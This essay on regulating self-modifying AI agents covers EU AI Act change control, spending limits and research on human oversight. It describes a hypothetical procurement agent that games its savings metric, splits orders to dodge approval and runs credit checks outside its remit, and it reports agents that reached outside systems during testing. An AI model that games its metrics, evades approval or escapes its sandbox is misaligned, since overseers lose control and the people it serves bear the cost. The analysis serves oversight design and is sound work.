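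An agent's behavior can change through its memory and tools alone, without new code or new weights. A saved note such as "this supplier's invoices are always correct" may lead it to skip a check. People can read such notes, but there may be thousands after a year.

| What changes | When a tester can examine it | What a saved copy must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Code, between rounds | Before anyone uses the new version | The code and the name of the exact model |
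| Code or tools, during a task | Only afterwards, unless the system pauses | The program as it was at that moment |
| Weights, during use | At whatever intervals the provider chooses | The full set of weights |
| Memory and tools | At any time, but they may change in the next session | The notes, tool list and permissions |

### Can a plan list changes that nobody has thought of?

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects each change to itself only after analyzing its latest failures, so nobody could list the changes at the start, which a predetermined change control plan requires.

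A maker could instead list broad categories of change, such as "more precise file editing". Two agents in the SWE-bench run made this kind of change. One added options to its editing command and scored 23.3%, while the other replaced the command and scored 40.5%. The plan would have covered both changes, so the category was a poor guide to their effect.

The plan's tests would still be useful. But if the maker required every variant to do at least as well as its parent, it would discard variants that later lead to better ones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. The maker could keep such variants in the laboratory and apply the rule only to versions it releases.

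The older designs work much better if a system rewrites itself in a laboratory and a person later releases one version, because the regulator can treat that version much like any other update. If the system rewrites itself while serving customers, every variant is released to them before anyone else has tested it.

### When is a self-modified system legally new?

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) points out that in the EU, each substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run took about two weeks and produced a new agent roughly every four hours, which is more often than any provider could do an assessment.

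The provider can avoid this by anticipating the changes, but Nannini and colleagues warn that the test becomes "unmeasurable by design" unless the provider defines a "runtime state boundary". This boundary specifies which parts of a running agent belong to the system the provider assessed.

For the housing agent, the provider would have to decide whether the notes on past cases are part of the system. If they are, the system changes every working day. If neither the notes nor the instructions drawn from them are part of it, the November rule about foreign bank accounts did not change the system, even though it stopped people's housing payments. The provider should include anything that can alter a decision and limit what the changing parts can do.

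### A general assistant that drifts into high-risk work

The housing agent at least has an assessed purpose. In one of CERRE's cases, the provider of a general assistant adds planning abilities and external tools, and a company connects the assistant to its internal systems. The assistant's actions then contribute to a high-risk purpose, although nobody deployed it for that.

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to fill three vacancies in the warehouse by June. The assistant finds the applications, ranks them and invites five people to interviews. A purpose-built tool that did this would be high-risk, but the assistant has no assessed baseline.

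It is also unclear who would be responsible. Under Article 25(1)(c), a company becomes the provider if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. In this case, the developer intended a general assistant, the employer bought one, and the manager asked for a result without saying how to get it. CERRE considers the provision "not well-suited" to a purpose that emerges from the system's behaviour, and asks the Commission for guidance.

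The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification partly answer this question. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if other parts of those materials indicated that such uses were feasible.

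This is a sensible default, because the developer can best build in restrictions. But even a sincere exclusion in a contract doesn't stop the assistant from ranking applicants. A provider that clearly rules out high-risk modifications can also avoid the duty under Article 25(2) to help a company that becomes the new provider. The exclusion would be more effective if it counted only when the software enforced it, for example by blocking the assistant from processing job applications.

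A system's purpose can also change through its users' habits. Ferrario and Hatherley list a move from "decision support" to "automated decision" as a change of intended purpose. A manager might check every invitation in March but let the assistant send them unchecked by June, without anyone altering the software or recording a decision.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) goes further and calls reliance on a static intended purpose the Act's "foundational flaw". This is too sweeping, since the concept works well enough for a service built to do one job. The paper is more persuasive when it argues that the division between provider and deployer breaks down for agents made of many components. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its component suppliers, but when an agent finds a new online tool during a task, the provider has no such agreement with the tool's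 owner.

### Can a sandbox contain an agent?

In 2026, AI agents reached external computer systems during testing, as described in OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and an independent METR investigation published the same month.

Researchers who work on self-modifying systems take precautions against this. The *Hyperagents* experiments ran in isolated environments with time limits and no general network access, but Zhang and colleagues write that such safeguards "may become increasingly strained or infeasible" as these systems become more capable. Before admitting an agent to a sandbox, a regulator should therefore have someone other than the applicant try to break out of the environment it will run in.

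Isolation also removes much of what the regulator wants to study. An agent that deals with suppliers or claimants must eventually be tested with real ones. The Act allows such tests for high-risk systems, but CERRE finds no equivalent route for other systems. The developer of the general assistant would therefore have no regulated way to find out whether it drifts into recruitment.

### Authorising limits instead of versions

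A regulator can decide what any version of an agent may do without knowing which version will be running next month. It could authorise a set of limits on the agent's tools, permissions, spending and number of running copies. The provider could then change the agent within those limits without a new application.

Limits on spending put a ceiling on some kinds of harm. If *n* copies can each spend at most *b* a day, and it takes *t* days to notice a fault and stop them, the largest possible loss is

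$$L = n\,b\,t$$

Ten copies, each with a daily limit of €5,000, could lose €700,000 in two weeks. If the owner notices in two days, the loss is at most €100,000. These maximums hold however much the agent has rewritten itself, provided it cannot change the limit. The bank or another separate system should therefore enforce the limit, since an agent that can delete markers from its log could also delete a spending check from its code. The formula covers only money, and an agent can leak a confidential file or treat people unfairly without spending any.

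Singapore has published guidance based partly on such limits. The government launched it in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The first part of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is about assessing and bounding risks in advance, which means choosing suitable uses and restricting an agent's powers, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI governance framework for agentic AI* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update in May added case studies and advice on agents from other companies, systems of several agents, and people's tendency to trust automated results too readily.

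The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. That accountability gives a careful company a reason to set limits, but unlike a licence, it doesn't let an outside body reject limits that are too wide.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* reports that US banking regulators' April 2026 guidance on managing models excludes generative and agentic AI, and that there is no official template for controlling changes to agents. The paper proposes a template for lending in which the agent may change only its harness and each change must pass a gate. The design has no mechanism for monitoring bias, so a change could pass the gate and still make the agent treat some groups of borrowers worse.

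Limits therefore need other measures alongside them. One is to retest the agent after an important change, such as a new tool, a new model, a certain number of self-made changes or a shift in results. Nannini and colleagues cite research in which the behaviour of multi-agent systems got worse unevenly over time, which is a reason not to rely on a fixed schedule. The choice of signpost matters too. According to the agent's notes from one *Hyperagents* run, its accuracy at paper review fell from 61% to 52% over two versions, while the share of papers it accepted rose from 53% to 94%. A small test could miss the fall in accuracy, but almost any test would catch the rise in acceptances.

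The provider should also keep logs and restorable copies where the agent cannot alter them. A copy has to include the agent's memory as well as its code. If engineers restore only the code, the agent may read the same misleading note in its memory and repeat the same mistake.

Finally, a person should approve any change to the update process, meaning the tests, the rule for keeping changes, the logs and the limits. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest. Providers will be tempted to make that part editable too. Preliminary results in *Hyperagents* suggest that a system can improve its own rule for choosing which earlier versions to build on, and a developer that forbids this may fall behind one that allows it.

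### An agent that buys supplies

Fintech News Singapore points out that agents can already process transactions and make payments, which brings a risk of unauthorised actions. Suppose a town council uses an agent to buy furniture and maintenance supplies. The agent asks for quotes, places orders, keeps notes on suppliers and revises its own instructions. It may place orders of up to €2,000 without approval and spend up to €40,000 a month, and it can use only approved suppliers. The council's bank enforces both spending limits.

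The council judges the agent by its savings, which it defines as the difference between the first quote and the price paid, as a share of the first quote. Over six months, four things go wrong:

- **Inflated savings.** The agent used to get a first quote of €1,000 and pay €900, a saving of 10%. It learns to ask the most expensive supplier first, gets a quote of €1,200 and pays €950. The saving rises to 21%, but the council pays €50 more.
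- **Split orders.** A €9,000 order for chairs needs approval, so the agent places five orders of €1,800.
- **Excluded suppliers.** After two late deliveries, the agent writes a note to avoid small firms, and their share of orders falls from 40% to 5%.
- **Credit checks.** Before paying deposits to self-employed suppliers, the agent starts asking for their bank statements and rating their finances. Buying supplies is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, but assessing the creditworthiness of individuals is.

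The table shows how each measure would do.

| Measure | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change plan | A new language model that fails the planned tests | All four faults, because nobody listed them |
| EU test for substantial modification | Very little, because the agent never needed a conformity assessment | The credit checks, until someone notices them and asks who the provider is |
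| Sandbox | Split orders, if the trial includes large purchases | Habits that develop later, such as avoiding small firms |
| Limit on each order | One very expensive mistake | The five orders for chairs |
| Monthly limit | Any spending above €40,000 | Poor or unfair purchases below it |
| Retest after changes to the instructions | Inflated savings, if testers use independent prices | The effect of the notes, if testers use a copy with an empty memory |
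| Logs and restorable copies | The note that led to a decision, once somebody looks | Money that the agent has already spent |
| Approval for changes to the update process | An attempt to edit the savings formula | Asking the most expensive supplier first, which leaves the formula alone |

The council could close most of these gaps cheaply, but only if it thought of the faults first. It could add up orders to the same supplier within a month, compare prices with those other councils pay, track the share of orders that goes to small firms, and block the agent from receiving bank statements. A tighter spending limit would reduce the damage even from faults nobody has thought of. With a limit of €200 per order, the agent could do little harm, but staff would have to approve most of the purchases it was meant to handle.

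The council may want to raise the limit once the agent has a good record. Suppose the agent has placed 3,000 orders without a serious error but has rewritten its instructions sixty times while doing so. The usual calculation would put the rate of serious errors below 1 in 1,000, but each version of the agent placed only a small share of the orders.

The record is better evidence about the process that produced the sixty versions, as long as that process stayed the same. If the agent has also changed how it chooses its revisions, the council should restart the count. Even with a fixed process, the next version may behave in a way no earlier one did, so the council should raise the limit in small steps.

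## Can human oversight remain meaningful as the system changes?

The town council relies on its staff to approve every order above €2,000 and every change to the agent's update process. Their approval protects the council only if they would notice a bad order or change, and staff can lose that ability after an update.

Human oversight means arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop a system. An overseer needs information about the system, the competence to judge its output, enough time, and the authority to overrule it. The overseer's work must also affect outcomes, since a caseworker who has all of these could still confirm every wrongful refusal the system makes.

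### What Article 14 requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

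Human oversight particularly targets risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The remaining risks are likely to be the hardest for the overseer to deal with.

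| What an overseer needs | What the Act provides | How an update can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits | The new version makes different mistakes |
| Competence | The deployer must choose competent, trained people | Their training describes the old version |
| Time | Article 14 does not mention it | The new version makes more decisions per day |
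| Authority | Overseers can override or stop the system | An agent acts before anyone can step in |
| A real effect | Oversight must be "effective", with no measure given | Nobody checks whether overseers still catch errors |

Article 14 does not mention updates either. But it applies throughout the period of use, so the sensible reading is that providers must keep overseers' knowledge current. When the housing service's February model began to treat unsigned letters as missing evidence, caseworkers no longer understood one of its important limitations. A stop button would not have helped, because they did not know anything was wrong.

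### Control without checking every decision

Philosophers have developed a different standard, *meaningful human control*, from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) gives two conditions for it. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the *tracing* condition, its outcomes must always be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

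The housing agent could satisfy much of Article 14 and still fail the tracking condition. In November it suspended payments because claimants had a certain type of foreign bank account, a reason nobody at the agency would have accepted. A well-designed system could also meet both conditions without anyone approving each decision, which is useful when there are too many to approve. However, it is harder for an inspector to check whether a system responds to the right reasons than whether it has a stop button.

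Updates make it harder to trace a decision to the person responsible. The November suspensions might trace back to the manager who bought the agent, the engineer who let it revise its instructions, or the caseworker on duty. If the agency simply names the caseworker, it has identified someone who had hardly any control, because the caseworker could not have known about the revision.

People can exercise control at different points. A caseworker can confirm each decision to refuse. A supervisor can watch the running service and halt it if refusals rise sharply. An official can decide whether the provider may install a new model. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) criticizes writers for often treating control and oversight as the same thing, and cites a more useful distinction between direct human action and a broader supervisory role. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) discusses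 auditing agents after the event, monitoring them in real time, and steering them.

The limits of human oversight depend on which job a rule assigns. Reviewing single decisions becomes impractical when there are too many of them. A supervisor who watches averages may miss harm to a small group, and an official who approves changes can't stop one that nobody reports.

### How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

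Most research on human oversight is discouraging, according to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). People, including experts, fail to act when an automated system gives no warning, and follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Training and explicit instructions to check the system do not remove the problem. Explanations can make it worse by increasing people's trust in incorrect recommendations. In one study, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

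People also reject good advice. American judges often overrule an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and some treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. How often a person disagrees with a system is therefore a poor measure of oversight, although some official guidance treats frequent agreement as a warning sign. Still, staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

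Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

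Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. A second check adds little if it misses the same cases as the first, and the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

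Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had no projects of their own to protect, so real users may be more careful. Still, real users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they think harder about a whole plan than about a single step late in the work. They may reject many plans for being clumsy rather than dangerous, however.

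Under Article 14, if a system identifies someone from biometric data such as a face, the deployer may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. Two people who each catch 80% of false matches will together catch 96% if their errors are independent, but far fewer if both trust the software too much.

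### Approving less and interrupting more

People change how they supervise an agent even when nobody updates it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that new Claude Code users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for newer users.

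Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures do not show that users step in at the right moments to prevent harm. In Anthropic's classification, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

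When other companies used Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with only 67% on the most complex. These figures are upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement. People therefore seem to check actions less often on the most complex tasks, even though those are the hardest to check.

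Anthropic concludes that lawmakers should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such a policy, but its experiment shows how little individual approvals can achieve. The data come mostly from programming, where a user can run the code to see if it works. A caseworker can't test a refusal of benefits that way, so monitoring and intervention may work less well in that setting.

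### When a better update makes the team worse

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how an update affects people who have learned where a system tends to go wrong. They built a game in which players sorted 150 objects as defective or not, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin.

Marvin's recommendations were right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern that players could learn, such as being wrong about every blue square. Accepting a correct recommendation earned a player 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could instead have the right answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Players who accepted every recommendation would break even on average, so they could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

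After 75 objects, the researchers updated Marvin to be right 85% of the time. For some players, it still made mistakes only on objects it had got wrong before, and these players earned more than they would have without an update. For others, the new version made mistakes on objects it used to get right. These players did worse than they would have without an update, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

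A worst case shows how this can happen. Suppose a player has learned to avoid the 20% of objects that Marvin gets wrong and accepts the rest, earning an average of 3.2 cents per object. After the update, all of Marvin's mistakes fall on objects she trusts. If she doesn't change her behaviour, she accepts 65 correct and 15 wrong recommendations in every 100, so her average earnings per object are

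$$0.65 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 0.2 \text{ cents}$$

She has lost 94% of her income by working with a more accurate system. The players at least found out after each object whether they had been right. Staff in a benefits office learn this from appeals, which can take months.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

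$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

Researchers trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every model became more accurate, but compatibility with the earlier version was only 40% to 76%. Real updates usually start from a better model, so they may be less disruptive.

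A high overall compatibility score can hide new errors concentrated in one group. In one hospital example, a doctor has learned to trust a system's predictions about elderly patients. An update raises the system's accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors for these patients. Compatibility, the share of the old version's correct predictions that the new version also gets right, must still be at least 93/95, or about 98%, because the new version is wrong about only 2% of all patients. But if one patient in ten is elderly and all the errors fall on them, the system could now be wrong about a fifth of the patients for whom the doctor trusts it most. The provider should therefore calculate compatibility separately for each important group.

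Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for mistakes that the old version did not make. If *L* is the ordinary measure of error, *D* the penalty and *λ* its weight, the model minimises

$$L_c = L + \lambda D$$

Bansal and colleagues found that developers could improve compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could make the model noticeably less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to ease this conflict by adapting updates to each user. One method gave a 72% improvement for one user in the data and a 21% deterioration for another. Personal versions would also make oversight harder, because colleagues could no longer warn each other about the same faults.

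Compatibility is sometimes the wrong aim. When parliament raised the income limit in July, many of the housing service's old answers became wrong, so caseworkers had to change their expectations whatever the provider did.

### Do overseers lose the skill they need?

To catch a machine's mistakes, people often need to be able to do the task themselves. A 2025 study of colonoscopy raised the fear that doctors could lose this ability. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and AI can point out growths in the picture. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the study, by Budzyń and colleagues, compared 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors in Poland did without AI, some in the three months before their clinics introduced it and some in the three months after.

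Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted procedures. Afterwards, the rate in unassisted procedures fell to 22.4%. This is a large drop, but the researchers did not assign the procedures at random, so differences between the patients or seasonal changes could explain part of it.

A newer trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

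| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had AI. Their rate was also higher afterwards, but the difference nearly disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each procedure, so it does not show that the doctors had learned from the AI. Three of the seven doctors, all with below-average rates at the start, did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate.

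The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The uncertainty range for Norway's experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The trial also had no randomly chosen comparison group. Skill loss is therefore a reasonable concern but not an established effect, even in colonoscopy. An employer can check whether its own staff are losing skill by giving them some cases without AI each month and tracking the results, which would also give them practice.

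### Five times as many actions for the same reviewer

Even a skilled, attentive overseer can fall behind when an update makes the system faster. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and 1% of them are harmful. A reviewer checks every action and catches 80% of the harmful ones, so two of the ten get through.

After an update, the agent takes 5,000 actions a day and only 0.5% are harmful. The reviewer can still check only 1,000, or a fifth of the total. Of the 25 harmful actions, five are in her sample and she catches four, so 21 get through. If *N* is the number of actions, *h* the share that are harmful, *r* the share she checks and *s* the share of harmful actions she catches among those, the number that get through is

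$$M = N h (1 - r s)$$

The update made each of the agent's actions half as likely to be harmful, and a test of the new version alone would show a clear improvement. But ten times as many harmful actions now get past the reviewer. This is partly because the agent is doing more work, but the share of its actions that are harmful and uncaught has also risen, from 0.2% to 0.42%.

| What the agency does | Harmful actions that get through each day |
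|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 |
| Trains the reviewer until she catches everything she checks | 20 |
| Has software pick out a fifth of the actions containing 80% of the harmful ones | 9 |
| Hires four more reviewers | 5 |
| Limits the agent to 1,000 actions a day | 1 |

Training the reviewer makes almost no difference here because they never see most of the actions. Software that selects suspicious actions helps a lot, but it is another AI system that can change or fail. The limit works best, as operating limits often do for agents, but the agency then gives up the extra work it wanted from the update.

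The reviewer could instead look quickly at all 5,000. This would be better than carefully checking a fifth of them if she caught more than 16% of the harmful actions, but Anthropic's testers fell below that rate in long sessions.

### Does an oversight rule protect people or the system?

Green thinks that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, which an agency can avoid by having someone click a button. Others rely on an official's discretion, or ask for "meaningful" oversight without defining the term. In his view, such rules make people feel safe about using bad algorithms, and move the blame from agency leaders and vendors to frontline staff with little power.

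One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, at sentencing. The court relied on judges to use discretion, and it upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without COMPAS. Green replies that a tool has no purpose if it may only support decisions already made, and that it needs to be good enough to change decisions if it does change them. If an agency expects staff to overrule an algorithm constantly, it should fix the algorithm or stop using it.

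The argument depends on two claims. The first, that people are unreliable overseers, has strong evidence behind it. The second, that governments would be more cautious without an oversight rule, is harder to prove, and Green supports it mainly with examples. Without the rule, an agency might reject a poor system, or it might use it with nobody checking.

Green accepts a role for both human judgement and algorithms, but he proposes that an agency first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. This would have helped before the housing service's launch in January, but the evidence would have been out of date by February. The agency would have to repeat at least the test of oversight after each important update to a changing system, and someone outside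 the agency would need the power to suspend its permission if the oversight failed the test.

### What good oversight would have to prove

Defenders of oversight can reply that many of the failures come from bad design. A reviewer who must approve hundreds of routine requests will stop reading them, but one who sees twenty unusual cases a day, with the relevant documents and enough time, may do much better. The Allegheny staff show that people can sometimes correct an algorithm. This defence is persuasive only if an agency measures how many errors its staff catch.

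The agency can measure how often reviewers catch errors by mixing cases with known errors into their work, as Utah could with invented patients. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 such errors, her catch rate is 80%, with a margin of about 11 percentage points either way. The agency could set a trigger at, say, 70%, below which it must slow the service down or add staff. This would give inspectors a way to check whether people oversee the system "effectively", as Article 14 requires.

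After an update, reviewers need to learn the new version's mistakes, and they learn slowly from ordinary work. The reviewer in the example above sees five harmful actions a day. If one in five is of a new kind and she needs twenty examples to learn to recognise it, she will need twenty working days, even if someone tells her each time she sees one. With monthly updates, she would finish learning just as the next version arrived.

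The provider can speed this up by collecting old cases on which the two versions disagree. Reviewers could then practise on a few dozen of these and find out immediately whether they were right, as the players did in Bansal and colleagues' game. For the February model, the practice set would have included many unsigned letters. The agency should test the reviewers again before the new version handles live claims, rather than rely on a message announcing "improved document handling". If the reviewers can't yet catch the new version's mistakes, the agency should put off the update.

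Retraining caseworkers for each update costs money, which usefully discourages updates that aren't worth making. If an update saves the agency €5,000 but retraining costs €20,000, the agency should skip that update or combine it with others. An urgent safety fix should not have to wait for retraining.

### Approving changes instead of single actions

An agency can also have people review the system's updates instead of some of its actions. Each update affects every action that follows, and people can spend more time on each decision when there are ten updates a year than when there are 5,000 actions a day. The higher rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions, though it doesn't show that they make them well.

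Suppose the reviewer in the example spends five days examining the update before its release, while the old version runs without her checking it. During that time, 40 harmful actions that she would have caught get through. If she finds and removes a fault responsible for a fifth of the new version's harmful actions, the number that get through each day falls from 21 to about 17. That reduction offsets the 40 in about ten days. If she finds nothing, the agency has lost five days of checking.

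For oversight to remain meaningful, the human overseer has to be told about every important change, including changes to the rented model and to the agent's own instructions. She needs test results she can trust, someone to explain them, and the power to refuse a change. She also has to be independent enough to refuse when the provider has already promised the update to its customers. If the agent revises itself every day, she would have to approve the limits on its revisions and the update process instead of each change.

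Managers could also start approving changes out of habit. A manager who receives three updates a week, each with a hundred pages of results, may end up approving 97% of them as well. The agency could guard against this by occasionally giving reviewers a test update with a known fault. It should also keep checking a random sample of live decisions, because reviewing updates won't catch drift, a new group of claimants, or a harmful combination like February's model with April's deadline.

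Some people also need a human to consider their case. Green points out that treating an individual fairly can require someone to weigh circumstances that a rule ignores. A tenant whose doctor is on holiday needs a caseworker who can accept the letter late, and he would not have had one even if the agency had approved the February model carefully. The agency should therefore keep some caseworkers who decide claims themselves, with enough time to listen and the authority to make exceptions. They would also be best able to notice when the next update goes wrong.
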